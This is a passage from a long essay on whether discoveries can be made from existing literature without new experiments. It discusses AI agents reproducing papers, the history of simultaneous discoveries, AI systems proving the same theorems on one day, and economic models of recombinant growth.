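GPT-6 Astra, which achieved the *PAPERBENCHX* result, earned 73 percent of the credit for setting up the scientific model and 69 percent for running it, but only 53 percent for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. There were 71 experiments that none of the ten agents fully reproduced. A specialist had already reproduced every one in the same software, so someone who knew the field could fill the gaps in the papers.

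Agents also had difficulty in early 2026 deciding whether a paper's results reproduce. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a system that gave the right verdict on 51 percent of 112 social science cases. Its accuracy was 75 percent on the easiest cases and 33 percent on the hardest. Scores on all these tests have been rising quickly, and agents can practice on computational papers any number of times, so the remaining gap may close soon.

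### Whether comparing many papers can fill the gaps

Someone who knows a field fills the gaps in a paper by remembering how other people do the same thing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built an agent that does this for machine learning papers. They started from Collins's later division of tacit knowledge into three kinds: *relational* knowledge, which authors could state but leave out; *somatic* knowledge, which comes from practice; and *collective* knowledge, which lies in a community's shared habits.

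For the first kind, the agent reads the code of papers that the target paper cites and works out which parts the target paper's authors probably reused. For the second, it runs its own version and corrects it based on the errors and results. For the third, it reproduces groups of similar papers and notes the tricks that keep working. On 40 recent papers, its programs' performance differed from that of the authors' own code by 10 percent on average.

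But Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions that the paper doesn't settle and that their agent could recover from other papers, code and trial runs, so the definition excludes anything the agent could never recover. The second step also depends on being able to run the experiment. An agent can try ten settings of a program in an afternoon without making a new observation, but a biologist who wants to try ten ways of preparing breast tissue has to do ten experiments.

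For laboratory work, comparison with other papers should be most useful for standard procedures. When one paper didn't say how to grow prostate tumors in mice, the cancer project's team used their own laboratory's usual method. An AI that had read thousands of similar papers could make a better guess, and it might identify an unnamed antibody by checking the same group's other publications.

Comparing papers might even reveal that a detail matters. If some papers on breast tissue mention stirring and others mention rocking, an AI could notice that the two sets report different mixtures of cells. This only works if enough authors recorded the detail and enough of them published disappointing results. But papers mostly describe the attempts that worked, so the literature largely omits the settings that ruin an experiment.

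Some experimental details that can affect results appear in hardly any papers. In 2014 Robert Sorge, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues reported that the smell of men stresses mice and rats, and that the stress dulls their response to pain. Pain researchers had rarely reported whether a man or a woman handled the animals, so nobody could have found this effect by comparing methods sections. Even specialists can't tell beforehand which details are important. When the cancer team planned to replace some cell lines from a bone cancer study with similar ones, the expert reviewers raised no objection. After the replication failed to find a significant effect, reviewers argued that the change of cells might be the reason.

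Protocol repositories such as protocols.io let researchers publish step-by-step instructions of any length and correct them later. Limited space is then no longer a reason to leave out details, which should help most with relational knowledge. Only a third of the experiments the cancer project started ran without changes, although its protocols were probably more thorough than most in a repository, and this shows roughly how much detailed protocols can help.

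Video can capture details that an author didn't think to mention. A recording of each laboratory would have shown the stirring and the rocking, and a film of someone building a laser would show the length of the wires. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published filmed methods since 2006. An AI that could watch all of these films might spot differences that the researchers missed. But film doesn't show how hard someone is pressing or what the room smells like, and no film exists of most experiments in the literature.

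## The historical record of simultaneous discovery

When two teams independently make the same discovery, they replicate each other's work by accident. Sociologists call such a discovery a *multiple*. The best-known multiple is natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had each worked out by 1858. Both had seen how species vary from place to place and had read Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay on how populations outgrow their food supply.

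Multiples are indirect evidence of undiscovered knowledge. If several people reach an idea independently, whatever they needed must already have been available. People probably didn't find every idea that was available at the time, and some may still be undiscovered. The strength of this argument depends on how common multiples are, whether the discoverers found the same thing, and whether they needed anything that wasn't yet in print.

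### Counting multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person, including the calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray). They argued that the supply of talented people changes little between generations, so the timing of a discovery must depend mainly on what a culture already knows. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* quotes their remark that the list "could be extended considerably".

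For a 1961 paper, the sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 multiple discoveries. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Only about a fifth happened within a single year, and about a third were spread over ten years or more. When someone repeats a published discovery ten years later without knowing about it, the first publication has effectively been lost.

Merton suspected that nearly all discoveries are potential multiples, and that many look unique only because scientists drop a project when someone else publishes first. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, acknowledged that other people had also made at least 32 of his discoveries. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, concluded that a genius makes discoveries that a considerable number of less talented scientists would eventually have made between them.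 But Merton pointed out that we usually know only about the people who succeeded. If 50 others worked on the same problem and failed, the discovery was much less inevitable than it looks.

These lists can't show how common multiples are, because nobody made a matching list of discoveries that happened only once. Newer studies use more systematic data. Michaël Bikard searched for pairs of papers by different teams that later authors regularly cite together in the same parentheses. An early version of this method found 578 recent multiples. The method relies on the citing specialists to judge whether two papers report the same thing, but it misses every case in which the slower team gave up before publishing.

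Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until they publish. If two teams deposit the same structure before either version becomes public, neither can have copied it from the database. Hill and Stein found that the losing teams were only slightly less likely to publish, though their papers received about 20 percent fewer citations. Losing a race in this field therefore doesn't usually keep a simultaneous discovery out of the published record.

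They also found that the most promising proteins attract the most competition. Scientists may therefore discover a popular idea several times while nobody looks for an unpopular one. But the teams in these races usually had to collect new data by growing crystals of the protein and measuring how the crystals scattered X-rays. The races are therefore evidence that several teams had the same question and the means to answer it, but not that the answer was already in the record.

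### Twelve discoverers of energy conservation

The historian Thomas Kuhn questioned whether people credited with a simultaneous discovery find the same thing. His essay "Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery" (1959) examines 12 people who worked out important parts of the idea of energy conservation between about 1830 and the mid-1850s.

Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludwig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz each published a general principle with numbers to support it. Sadi Carnot and three others considered only heat and mechanical work, and calculated how much work was equivalent to a given amount of heat. Michael Faraday and three others believed that electricity, heat, magnetism and motion were forms of a single force, but did not express this as a quantitative law.

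Kuhn concluded that the people credited with discovering energy conservation had found different pieces, which look like one theory only to someone who already knows how they fit together. If so, some entries in Ogburn and Thomas's list are multiples only in hindsight. This makes the case more like Swanson's, because for years parts of the law were in print in work on engines, physiology and electricity, and few people could see that they belonged together.

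Kuhn explained the timing partly by new observations. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 led to a series of experiments that turned chemical action into electricity, electricity into magnetism, and magnetism back into electricity. Before these experiments, scientists had much less reason to think that such different phenomena could be converted into one another.

Mayer, however, derived his number entirely from published measurements. A gas takes more heat to warm by one degree if it is free to expand than if it is sealed in a rigid container. Mayer assumed that the extra heat turns into the work of pushing back the surrounding air. In 1842, using measurements that had been in print for more than ten years, he calculated that the heat needed to warm a given weight of water by 1°C could lift that weight about 365 meters. The modern figure is 427 meters.

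Mayer's figure was about 15 percent too low because the published measurements of how much heat air absorbs were inaccurate. By 1850 Joule's experiments had produced a figure within 1 percent of the modern one. The existing literature was enough to reveal the principle and a rough value, but a precise value required new measurements.

### Simonton's chance model

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in the late 1970s that multiples don't show that discoveries are inevitable, because chance alone would produce them. Suppose that many scientists each have a small chance of finding any given idea, and that the average idea is found μ times. The share of ideas found exactly k times then follows the *Poisson distribution*:

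P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

If μ is 1, the shares are:

| Times discovered | Share of ideas |
|---|---|
| Never | 37% |
| Once | 37% |
| Twice | 18% |
| Three times or more | 8% |

About 26 percent of ideas are multiples, although none of them was inevitable. The first row would also be an estimate of how much remains undiscovered, with one undiscovered idea for every idea that exactly one person has found.

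The value of μ has to come from incomplete lists. In the model, the number of ideas found three times divided by the number found twice should equal μ/3. Merton counted 51 ideas found three times and 179 found twice, which gives a μ of 0.85 and would leave 43 percent of ideas undiscovered. The number found four times divided by the number found three times should equal μ/4. Merton counted 17 found four times, which gives a μ of 1.33 and would leave 26 percent undiscovered. He counted six found five times, and dividing that by the 17 found four times should give μ/5, so μ would be 1.76 and 17 percent would be undiscovered.

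If the model were right, these estimates would differ only by chance. They rise because the list has too many ideas with four or more discoverers to fit the model. Historians may be more likely to notice large multiples, or some ideas may be much easier to find than others.

If some ideas are harder to discover than others, many more could be undiscovered than the simple model predicts. Suppose half of all ideas are easy, with a mean of 1.9 discoveries each, and half are hard, with a mean of 0.1. The overall mean is still 1, and 29 percent of ideas are multiples, close to the 26 percent in the simple model. But 53 percent of ideas are undiscovered instead of 37 percent, and most of those are hard.

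The missing single discoveries matter even more. If there are really 20 ideas found once for every idea found twice, then μ is 0.1 and about 90 percent of ideas are undiscovered.

Communication between scientists biases estimates of μ in both directions. When news of a discovery makes other teams stop work, a likely multiple is recorded as a single discovery, so the estimate of μ is too low and the estimated undiscovered share is too high. Rivals who pick up the same hint at a conference are more likely to find the same thing, which has the opposite effect. Simonton's model explains why multiples occur without discoveries being inevitable, but there are too many unknowns to use it to estimate how much is left to find.

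Even a correct percentage would not measure undiscovered public knowledge, because the model counts every idea that scientists could have found, including those that required an experiment.

### New instruments and late ideas

Many simultaneous discoveries followed the invention of a new instrument. Galileo and the German astronomer Simon Marius both saw moons around Jupiter in January 1610, one day apart by Marius's account. The telescope had become public less than two years earlier, and no one could have found the moons by reading books printed before it. Such cases show only that a discovery could be made once new data had arrived, which is the main objection to using simultaneous discoveries as evidence of undiscovered knowledge.

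Some simultaneous discoveries came from old data. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately used its recorded positions to calculate where an unknown planet might be pulling on it. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier had given and found Neptune within one degree of it. Earlier observers had already recorded Neptune as a star. Galileo drew it in his notebooks in the winter of 1612–13, and a French observatory logged it twice in 1795.

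Some simultaneous discoveries in mathematics required no data. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai each published an apparently consistent geometry in which a line can have many parallels through the same point. Carl Friedrich Gauss had privately reached similar conclusions. The axioms they started from were more than 2,000 years old, but the mistaken belief that Euclid's geometry was the only possible one had held mathematicians back. In 1733 Giovanni Saccheri derived some of the new geometry's theorems but rejected them because he was trying to prove that belief.

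An idea can also go undiscovered because nobody has a use for it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who worked for British intelligence, invented an encryption method in which the key for encrypting a message can be public. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently invented essentially the same method in 1977, while Cocks's work was still secret. The method depends on a theorem Leonhard Euler published in the 18th century, but hardly anyone needed such a cipher before computers began exchanging messages.

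Late ideas like these are better evidence of undiscovered knowledge than most multiples, because we can date their ingredients. They also show that counting multiples misses useful ideas that interest nobody, however easy they are to find, because simultaneous discoveries tend to happen when several people have become interested in the same problem.

### Papers ignored for decades

Biologists mostly ignored Mendel's work on peas for more than 30 years. Then, in 1900, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each reported similar experiments and cited Mendel's paper, though historians disagree about how independently the three men worked and how well Tschermak understood the result.

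New observations partly explain why biologists were more receptive in 1900. Since Mendel's paper, microscopists had described chromosomes and how cells divide them, which gave his hereditary factors a plausible physical basis. But some supporting evidence had been in print since 1868, when Darwin described crossing ordinary snapdragons with plants that had an abnormal, symmetrical flower. The first generation all had ordinary flowers. Of 127 plants in the next generation, 88 had ordinary flowers, 37 had abnormal ones and two were in between.

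Mendel's theory predicts a ratio of three to one, or about 95 ordinary plants and 32 abnormal ones. Chance could easily account for the difference from Darwin's counts. Darwin, who seems never to have read Mendel's paper, did not recognize the ratio. An AI that had read both publications in 1868 could have used Darwin's plants as an independent test of Mendel's theory without growing any more.

Qing Ke and colleagues scored papers for delayed recognition in a 2015 study, the search for "Sleeping Beauties" that Scientific American described. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to those in its most-cited year, then measured how far its citations fell below that line in the years between. A paper whose annual citations rise by one each year scores zero. A paper with no citations in its first nine years and ten in the tenth scores 40.

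The scores showed no clear boundary between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree rather than a rare accident. One high-scoring paper, a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, became popular only after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004. Chemists could then use the recipe as a step toward making graphene. A reader in 1990 would have understood the paper but had little reason to single it out.

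### Two AI proofs on the same day

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed this conjecture in the late 1970s. It concerns two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has about 2.4 quintillion products. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant, and the new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

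Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. For an n-by-n table, Anthropic proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)), where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n, which is what the conjecture requires.

Aaronson thinks the techniques look similar. Both proofs compress a computation in a difficult way and then use diagonalization, a 19th-century method that constructs something different from every item on a list. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) adds that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory from the 1980s.

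Many of the methods used in the proofs had therefore been in print for decades, and neither proof needed a new observation, so in that respect the case supports the argument from multiples much better than Jupiter's moons do. The new instrument in this case was the AI. Working out how to use the methods was still most of the achievement, and it took more than putting two papers side by side.

Some evidence suggests that neither company copied the other. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the releases were about four hours apart and that the proofs differ at some key steps. One proof also has a weaker bound, which a copy probably would not have had. The close timing is less remarkable than it seems, because a company with a finished proof has good reason to publish it as soon as a rival does. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026)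 reports that the same two companies had also announced results on the same day in October, when both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems.

Even without copying, the AI systems are less independent than Darwin and Wallace were. They have presumably learned from many of the same papers and textbooks, and their makers choose targets from the same famous problems. Two human mathematicians also share an education, but each has read a different small part of the literature. Two AI systems are more likely to have the same strengths and blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that an idea was easy for anyone to reach. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data, as in Mestre's dispute with Anthropic over the DNA repeats.

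Two discoveries are hardly independent when both teams use the same model. Hall describes a case from July 2026 in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, had heard the same open question at Berkeley: whether an efficient code could, without relying on unproven assumptions, stop someone from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. Ragavan had tried to solve it a couple of years earlier and failed.

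Ragavan gave the problem to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and redirected it every two hours. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth used the same model in a system that proposed and criticized solutions. The two teams submitted their papers three hours apart, and both credited the model with the main ideas. This could count as a simultaneous discovery by Bikard's method, but the two results were not really independent because both teams used the same model.

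Human contact can also connect AI projects. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted an account of related progress hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. He described his work with Levent Alpöge and his interactions with OpenAI. The two efforts were therefore not separate discoveries in Merton's sense.

Repeated runs can still help show how much luck a discovery took, which historical cases can't do. In *AI #170*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's model Mythos could also solve the unit distance problem, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with a different one. If several routes lead to an answer, finding it took less luck. Researchers can also record every failed run, which would supply the number Merton said was missing.

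The overlap between the problems two systems solve could give an estimate of how many solvable problems remain. Suppose one system solves 40 problems from a list and another solves 30, including 20 of the same ones. The second has solved half of the first one's 40, so if the systems are independent, it has probably solved about half of all the solvable problems. That would make about 60 solvable problems, of which the two have solved 50. But if the systems learned from the same text and tend to solve the same problems, the overlap is larger than it would be for independent systems, and more than ten solvable problems are probably left.

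## Economic models of new ideas as combinations of old ones

Every new idea can be combined with others, so the supply of solvable problems can grow, although an estimate of how many remain treats it as fixed. Economists call growth through such combinations *recombinant growth*. Their models help show whether an AI working from existing literature and data would run out of combinations to try, or run out of time and money first.

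### Weitzman's model

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. Researchers take two existing ideas, spend money trying to combine them, and sometimes get a useful new idea. They can then combine the new idea with all the others. Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials in a light bulb before finding a filament that worked. Once the bulb existed, other inventors could use it to make desk lamps and headlights.

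A pool of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas and supposes that 1 percent of all pairs are useful. In each round, researchers test every pair that nobody has tested before. Rounding down, the pool grows like this:

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
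| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Exponential growth adds the same percentage each round. This pool grows by 49 percent in the first round, 840 percent in the sixth and about 8,700 percent in the seventh, so it eventually exceeds any exponential.

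The essay then supposes that each test costs $1 million. At that price, the whole US economy of 2020, $21 trillion, could have paid for 21 million tests. The sixth round would cost about $1.6 trillion, which is affordable, but the seventh would cost $153 trillion. From then on there are more pairs than anyone can test, so adding more makes no difference, and progress depends on how much people spend on testing. If they spend a constant share of their income, and useful ideas raise that income in proportion, the economy grows at a steady rate. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

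Slow growth followed by an explosion resembles the history of the world economy up to the industrial revolution. In 2019 Roger Koppl and colleagues argued that random tinkering would eventually have led to an industrial revolution somewhere. But many other processes would produce a similar curve, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the model.

The explosion also depends on the useful share staying at 1 percent. Suppose instead that the share halves whenever the pool doubles, because people find the easy combinations first. The same 100 ideas then yield 49 new ones in the first round, followed by 40, 35, 32 and 29. Discovery slows even though the number of pairs still grows in every round.

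### Jones's recipes

Weitzman's model classifies ideas only as useful or useless, so it doesn't capture that the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) therefore gives every combination a quality and assumes that people use only the best one they have found. A recipe can include any number of the available ingredients, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes, most of them bad. George Akerlof reportedly raised this concern when the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, giving chicken ice cream as an example of a bad combination.

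How good the best recipe is depends on how rare the very good ones are. Suppose that quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of one unit. Then about 37 percent of recipes are better than one unit, 14 percent are better than two and 5 percent are better than three. The best of K recipes has an average quality of about:

ln K + 0.58

Increasing the number of ingredients from ten to twenty raises the number of possible recipes about a thousandfold, from 1,024 to 1,048,576. The quality of the best recipe not quite doubles, from about 7.5 to about 14.4.

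Since ln(2^N) is about 0.69 × N, each extra ingredient adds about 0.69 units to the quality of the best recipe, however many ingredients there are already. If the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated grows by 2 percent a year, so does the quality of the best recipe in the long run. The number of recipes grows much faster, but better ones become so much harder to find that quality grows only at a steady rate.

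Other distributions give very different results. The *tail* of a distribution is the part with the rare, very good recipes, and a thicker tail has more of them.

| Distribution of quality | Improvement in the best recipe from 10 to 20 ingredients | Long-run growth if ingredients grow at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | 1.3 times | Slows toward zero |
| Normal | 1.5 times | Steady, at half the rate of the ingredients |
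| Exponential | 1.9 times | Steady, at the same rate as the ingredients |
| Lognormal | About 5 times | Accelerates |
| Pareto (thick tail) | 32 times | Explodes |

(The Gompertz and Pareto figures are for versions in which the share of recipes better than x is exp(1 − eˣ) and 1/x², respectively.) Nobody has measured the distribution for real ideas, so we can't tell from the model which row applies.

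Jones also assumes that researchers can evaluate an enormous number of recipes. Going from 20 ingredients to 21 adds about a million recipes, and going from 40 to 41 adds about 1.1 trillion. Jones argues that people can immediately discard unpromising recipes, such as chicken ice cream, and spend time only on the promising ones, much as chess grandmasters consider only a few of the possible moves. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly wrote that sterile combinations never enter an inventor's mind.

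If researchers had to pay to test every recipe, as in Weitzman's model, growth would slow. With the exponential distribution, testing two million recipes instead of one million raises the value of the best one from 14.4 to 15.1, a gain of about 5 percent for twice the money. The value of an AI therefore depends heavily on whether it can reject bad combinations without testing them.

Jones also assumes, for simplicity, that the quality of one recipe is unrelated to the quality of any other, even if they share most of their ingredients. This makes good recipes look harder to find than they are. In reality, similar combinations often do about equally well, and an AI can learn from such similarities, although this helps least with combinations that are unlike anything people have tried.

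### The burden of knowledge

People can only combine ideas they know or can look up. In 2009 another economist, Benjamin Jones, described a "burden of knowledge" that grows as science advances. Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and each researcher can master a smaller share of the whole. This would help explain why people now finish their doctorates later and why research teams have grown.

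*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) presents a model of recombinant growth, in which new ideas come from combining old ones. If the world has A ideas, each researcher has access to A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher has access to 100 ideas in a world of 10,000, or 1 percent, and to 1,000 ideas in a world of a million, or 0.1 percent.

Teamwork greatly increases the number of possible combinations. Two researchers who each know 100 ideas, with none in common, can make about 2 × 2^100 combinations separately and 2^200 together. Nearly all of the combinations they can make together mix ideas from both people, as Swanson's links mixed nutrition research with research on Raynaud's.

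Agrawal and colleagues distinguish AI that helps researchers find existing knowledge, which raises φ, from AI that predicts which combinations will be valuable. In their model, better access permanently raises the growth rate. In the simplest case, the long-run rate is:

growth rate = growth in the number of researchers ÷ (1 − φ)

If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, the number of ideas grows by 2 percent a year when φ is 0.5 and by 4 percent when φ is 0.75. For an AI that had read everything, φ would be 1, and the formula would give no finite growth rate.

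Better prediction gives only a temporary boost in this model, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search method. Without this assumption, even a slight lasting ability to benefit from the growing number of combinations would eventually make growth accelerate without limit.

A set of 266 ideas has about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. The US patent system has more than 150,000 technology subclasses, and the number of ways to combine them has over 45,000 digits.

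But these figures include combinations of thousands of ideas at once, while most of Swanson's links involved two topics and a few intermediate steps. The 150,000 subclasses make only about 11 billion pairs and 560 trillion sets of three. At a hypothetical hundredth of a cent each, an AI could examine every pair for about $1.1 million and every set of three for about $56 billion. For combinations this small, judging them correctly is harder than getting through them all.

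### Testing as the bottleneck

A later model by the same economists separates choosing a combination from testing it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023), an AI or a person ranks possible designs for, say, a drug. Researchers test them from the top of the list and stop when one works or when the next is too unlikely to work to justify the cost of testing it. If a success is worth $10 million and a test costs $100,000, they should test any design with at least a 1 percent chance of working.

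A better ranking of designs can help a lot even if the tests are no faster. If each design has a 2 percent chance of working, five tests give a 10 percent chance of at least one success. If an AI picks five designs with a 20 percent chance each, the chance of at least one success rises to 67 percent. However, Agrawal and colleagues warn that much of the gain may be lost without investment in testing. Faster tests help most when designs are tested one after another, because researchers can stop as soon as one works.

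Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages, whose productivities they multiply together. Here is an example with made-up numbers. In a given year, a team has a 50 percent chance of finding a good question and a 20 percent chance of finding an idea that might answer it. It can then run 50 tests, each with a 1 percent chance of success:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.05

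That is one discovery every 20 years. If AI raised the chances for questions and ideas to 100 percent and the chance for each test to 10 percent, the team would make five discoveries a year with the same laboratory. But no chance can exceed 100 percent, and if every test were certain to succeed, the team would already know the answers and wouldn't need the tests. So at some point the team can speed up only by running more tests.

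Other economists expect bottlenecks to matter sooner. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points out that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5 percent. Blekhman also describes a startup called Capable, which says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The AI that designs drugs is only one of the six parts of Capable's system, and the others include rapid synthesis and tests on cells and mice.

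Blekhman's arithmetic is right for a single project, but it leaves out the choice of project. If better hypotheses raised the share of successful projects from one in 20 to one in five, a laboratory would make four times as many discoveries without working any faster.

The same reasoning about bottlenecks leads to modest forecasts for the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which the slowest tasks hold back the rest. In this model, output is only 4 percent above its normal path after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that this view largely explains why economists expect so much less from AI than the people who build it do.

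Such forecasts depend on which tasks stay slow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of deciding which hypothesis to test, which people must still do. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment will remain indispensable for the next ten years or so. This already looks doubtful for mathematics, since AI agents worked out how to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, although people chose it.

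The bottleneck also differs between fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a drug or a computer chip is a physical process, whereas an AI can write and test software thousands of times entirely on a computer. Mathematics is like software in this respect. An AI limited to existing literature and data could therefore keep building on its own results in mathematics, but in medicine it would soon be combining untested guesses.

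Weitzman's model shows how quickly this becomes a problem. In the example with 100 ideas, the first round produces 4,950 pairs, of which 49 are useful. If nobody can test them, the AI has to keep all 4,950 and combine them with one another and with the original ideas, which makes about 12.7 million new pairs. Only 60 of these are useful, about one in 210,000, compared with one in 100 when researchers test each round before starting the next. An AI could improve these odds by judging which pairs are plausible, but its mistakes would still accumulate from round to round.

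### Evidence from patents and papers

Patents provide some evidence that inventions are combinations. Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. They also found that new patents still draw on more than 80 percent of all the technologies ever developed. Hyejin Youn and colleagues (2015) used the patent office's technology codes for 1790 to 2010 and found that the share of inventions introducing a new combination was steadier, at about 60 percent. The share evidently depends on how one classifies technologies, but both studies found that new combinations are common and show no sign of running out.

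New combinations are riskier than familiar ones. Lee Fleming (2001) examined more than 17,000 US patents and measured their usefulness by later citations. Patents that used unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more, so they included more failures and more breakthroughs. This is a reason to doubt that an AI should always choose the combination most likely to work.

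Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined which journals were cited together in 17.9 million scientific papers. Papers that cited mostly conventional pairs of journals along with a few very unusual ones did best, and were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited 5 percent. Feng Shi and James Evans (2023) built a model that predicts which concepts and sources will appear together in papers and patents. Work whose combinations were improbable under the model was more likely to be highly cited, and it often came from researchers working in a field far from their own.

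These studies support Swanson's view that connections between fields are valuable. But citations measure attention, and people may cite a surprising paper to disagree with it. Patents and papers also cover only combinations that somebody thought worth publishing. An unusual combination that an expert had good reason to try is much more promising than one that a program picks at random, so these success rates do not predict how untried combinations would do.

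Charles Jones also uses patent counts as indirect evidence of how the quality of ideas is distributed. Samuel Kortum proposed in 1997 that ideas come from a thick-tailed Pareto distribution. In his model, improvements are large enough that a constant number per year keeps the economy growing at a steady rate. That fitted the data at the time, since American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985.

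In Jones's model, the tail is thin and each improvement is small, so steady growth requires more and more improvements. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so there is an even chance that the best recipe is a new one. The number of improvements therefore rises with the number of ingredients researchers evaluate each year.

US patents rose to 390,000 in 2019, including 186,000 for American inventors, which fits Jones's model better than Kortum's. Part of the rise came from changes in patent law, so Jones also cites a count of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their number grew more than 20-fold over the 20th century, though it hardly changed between 1950 and 1980. Jones also notes that academic publications have grown by 3 to 4 percent a year since 1970, but this is weaker support, because paper mills and formulaic studies of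 health surveys have shown how easily publications can multiply without new ideas.

### Falling research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb reported in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in agriculture and medicine, and calculated that it halves about every 13 years across the US economy.

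One reply is that new researchers may work on new products instead of improving the old ones. Each product would then improve at the usual rate, even as the total number of researchers grew. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes several theories of this kind. These theories could explain the result for the whole economy, but not the one for chips, where all the researchers worked on the same kind of product.

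In a model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025), each technology gets harder to improve until its makers run out of ideas, and new firms replace it with one that has more room for improvement. Research productivity can then fall in every existing technology while the economy keeps growing at a steady rate. If this is right, studies of long-established technologies such as chips overstate the problem.

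Agrawal and colleagues use Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity in their own model, but they question it because it counts a doubling as the same achievement whatever the starting point. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in the early 1970s and means adding billions now. If productivity is measured by transistors added per researcher, it has risen enormously. The objection is fair, but incomes need proportional gains to keep growing by 2 percent a year, and by that standard research has become less productive.

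Low research productivity does not show that combinations are running out. In Jones's example with an exponential distribution, the supply of combinations is practically unlimited, yet even doubling the number of tests brings little improvement. We should expect low productivity when good combinations are rare and tests are expensive. If the main cause is instead that researchers know too small a share of the literature, an AI that had read all of it should help a great deal.

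The models give good reason to think that possible combinations will not run out, because their number grows much faster than anyone's ability to test them. But the economists had to assume how many combinations are useful and how much it costs to test one, and the value of the supply depends on both. At $1 million per test, a discovery costs about $10 billion if one candidate in 10,000 is real, as may be true of a crude literature search. The cost would fall to about $10 million if an AI could produce a list on which one candidate in ten is real.

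## Arguments about how much could be learned without new observation

Economists can treat experiments as a cost without saying how many a sufficiently intelligent researcher could skip. Two essays published within months of each other in 2008 gave almost opposite answers about how many that would be, and people still make much the same arguments.

### Thinkism

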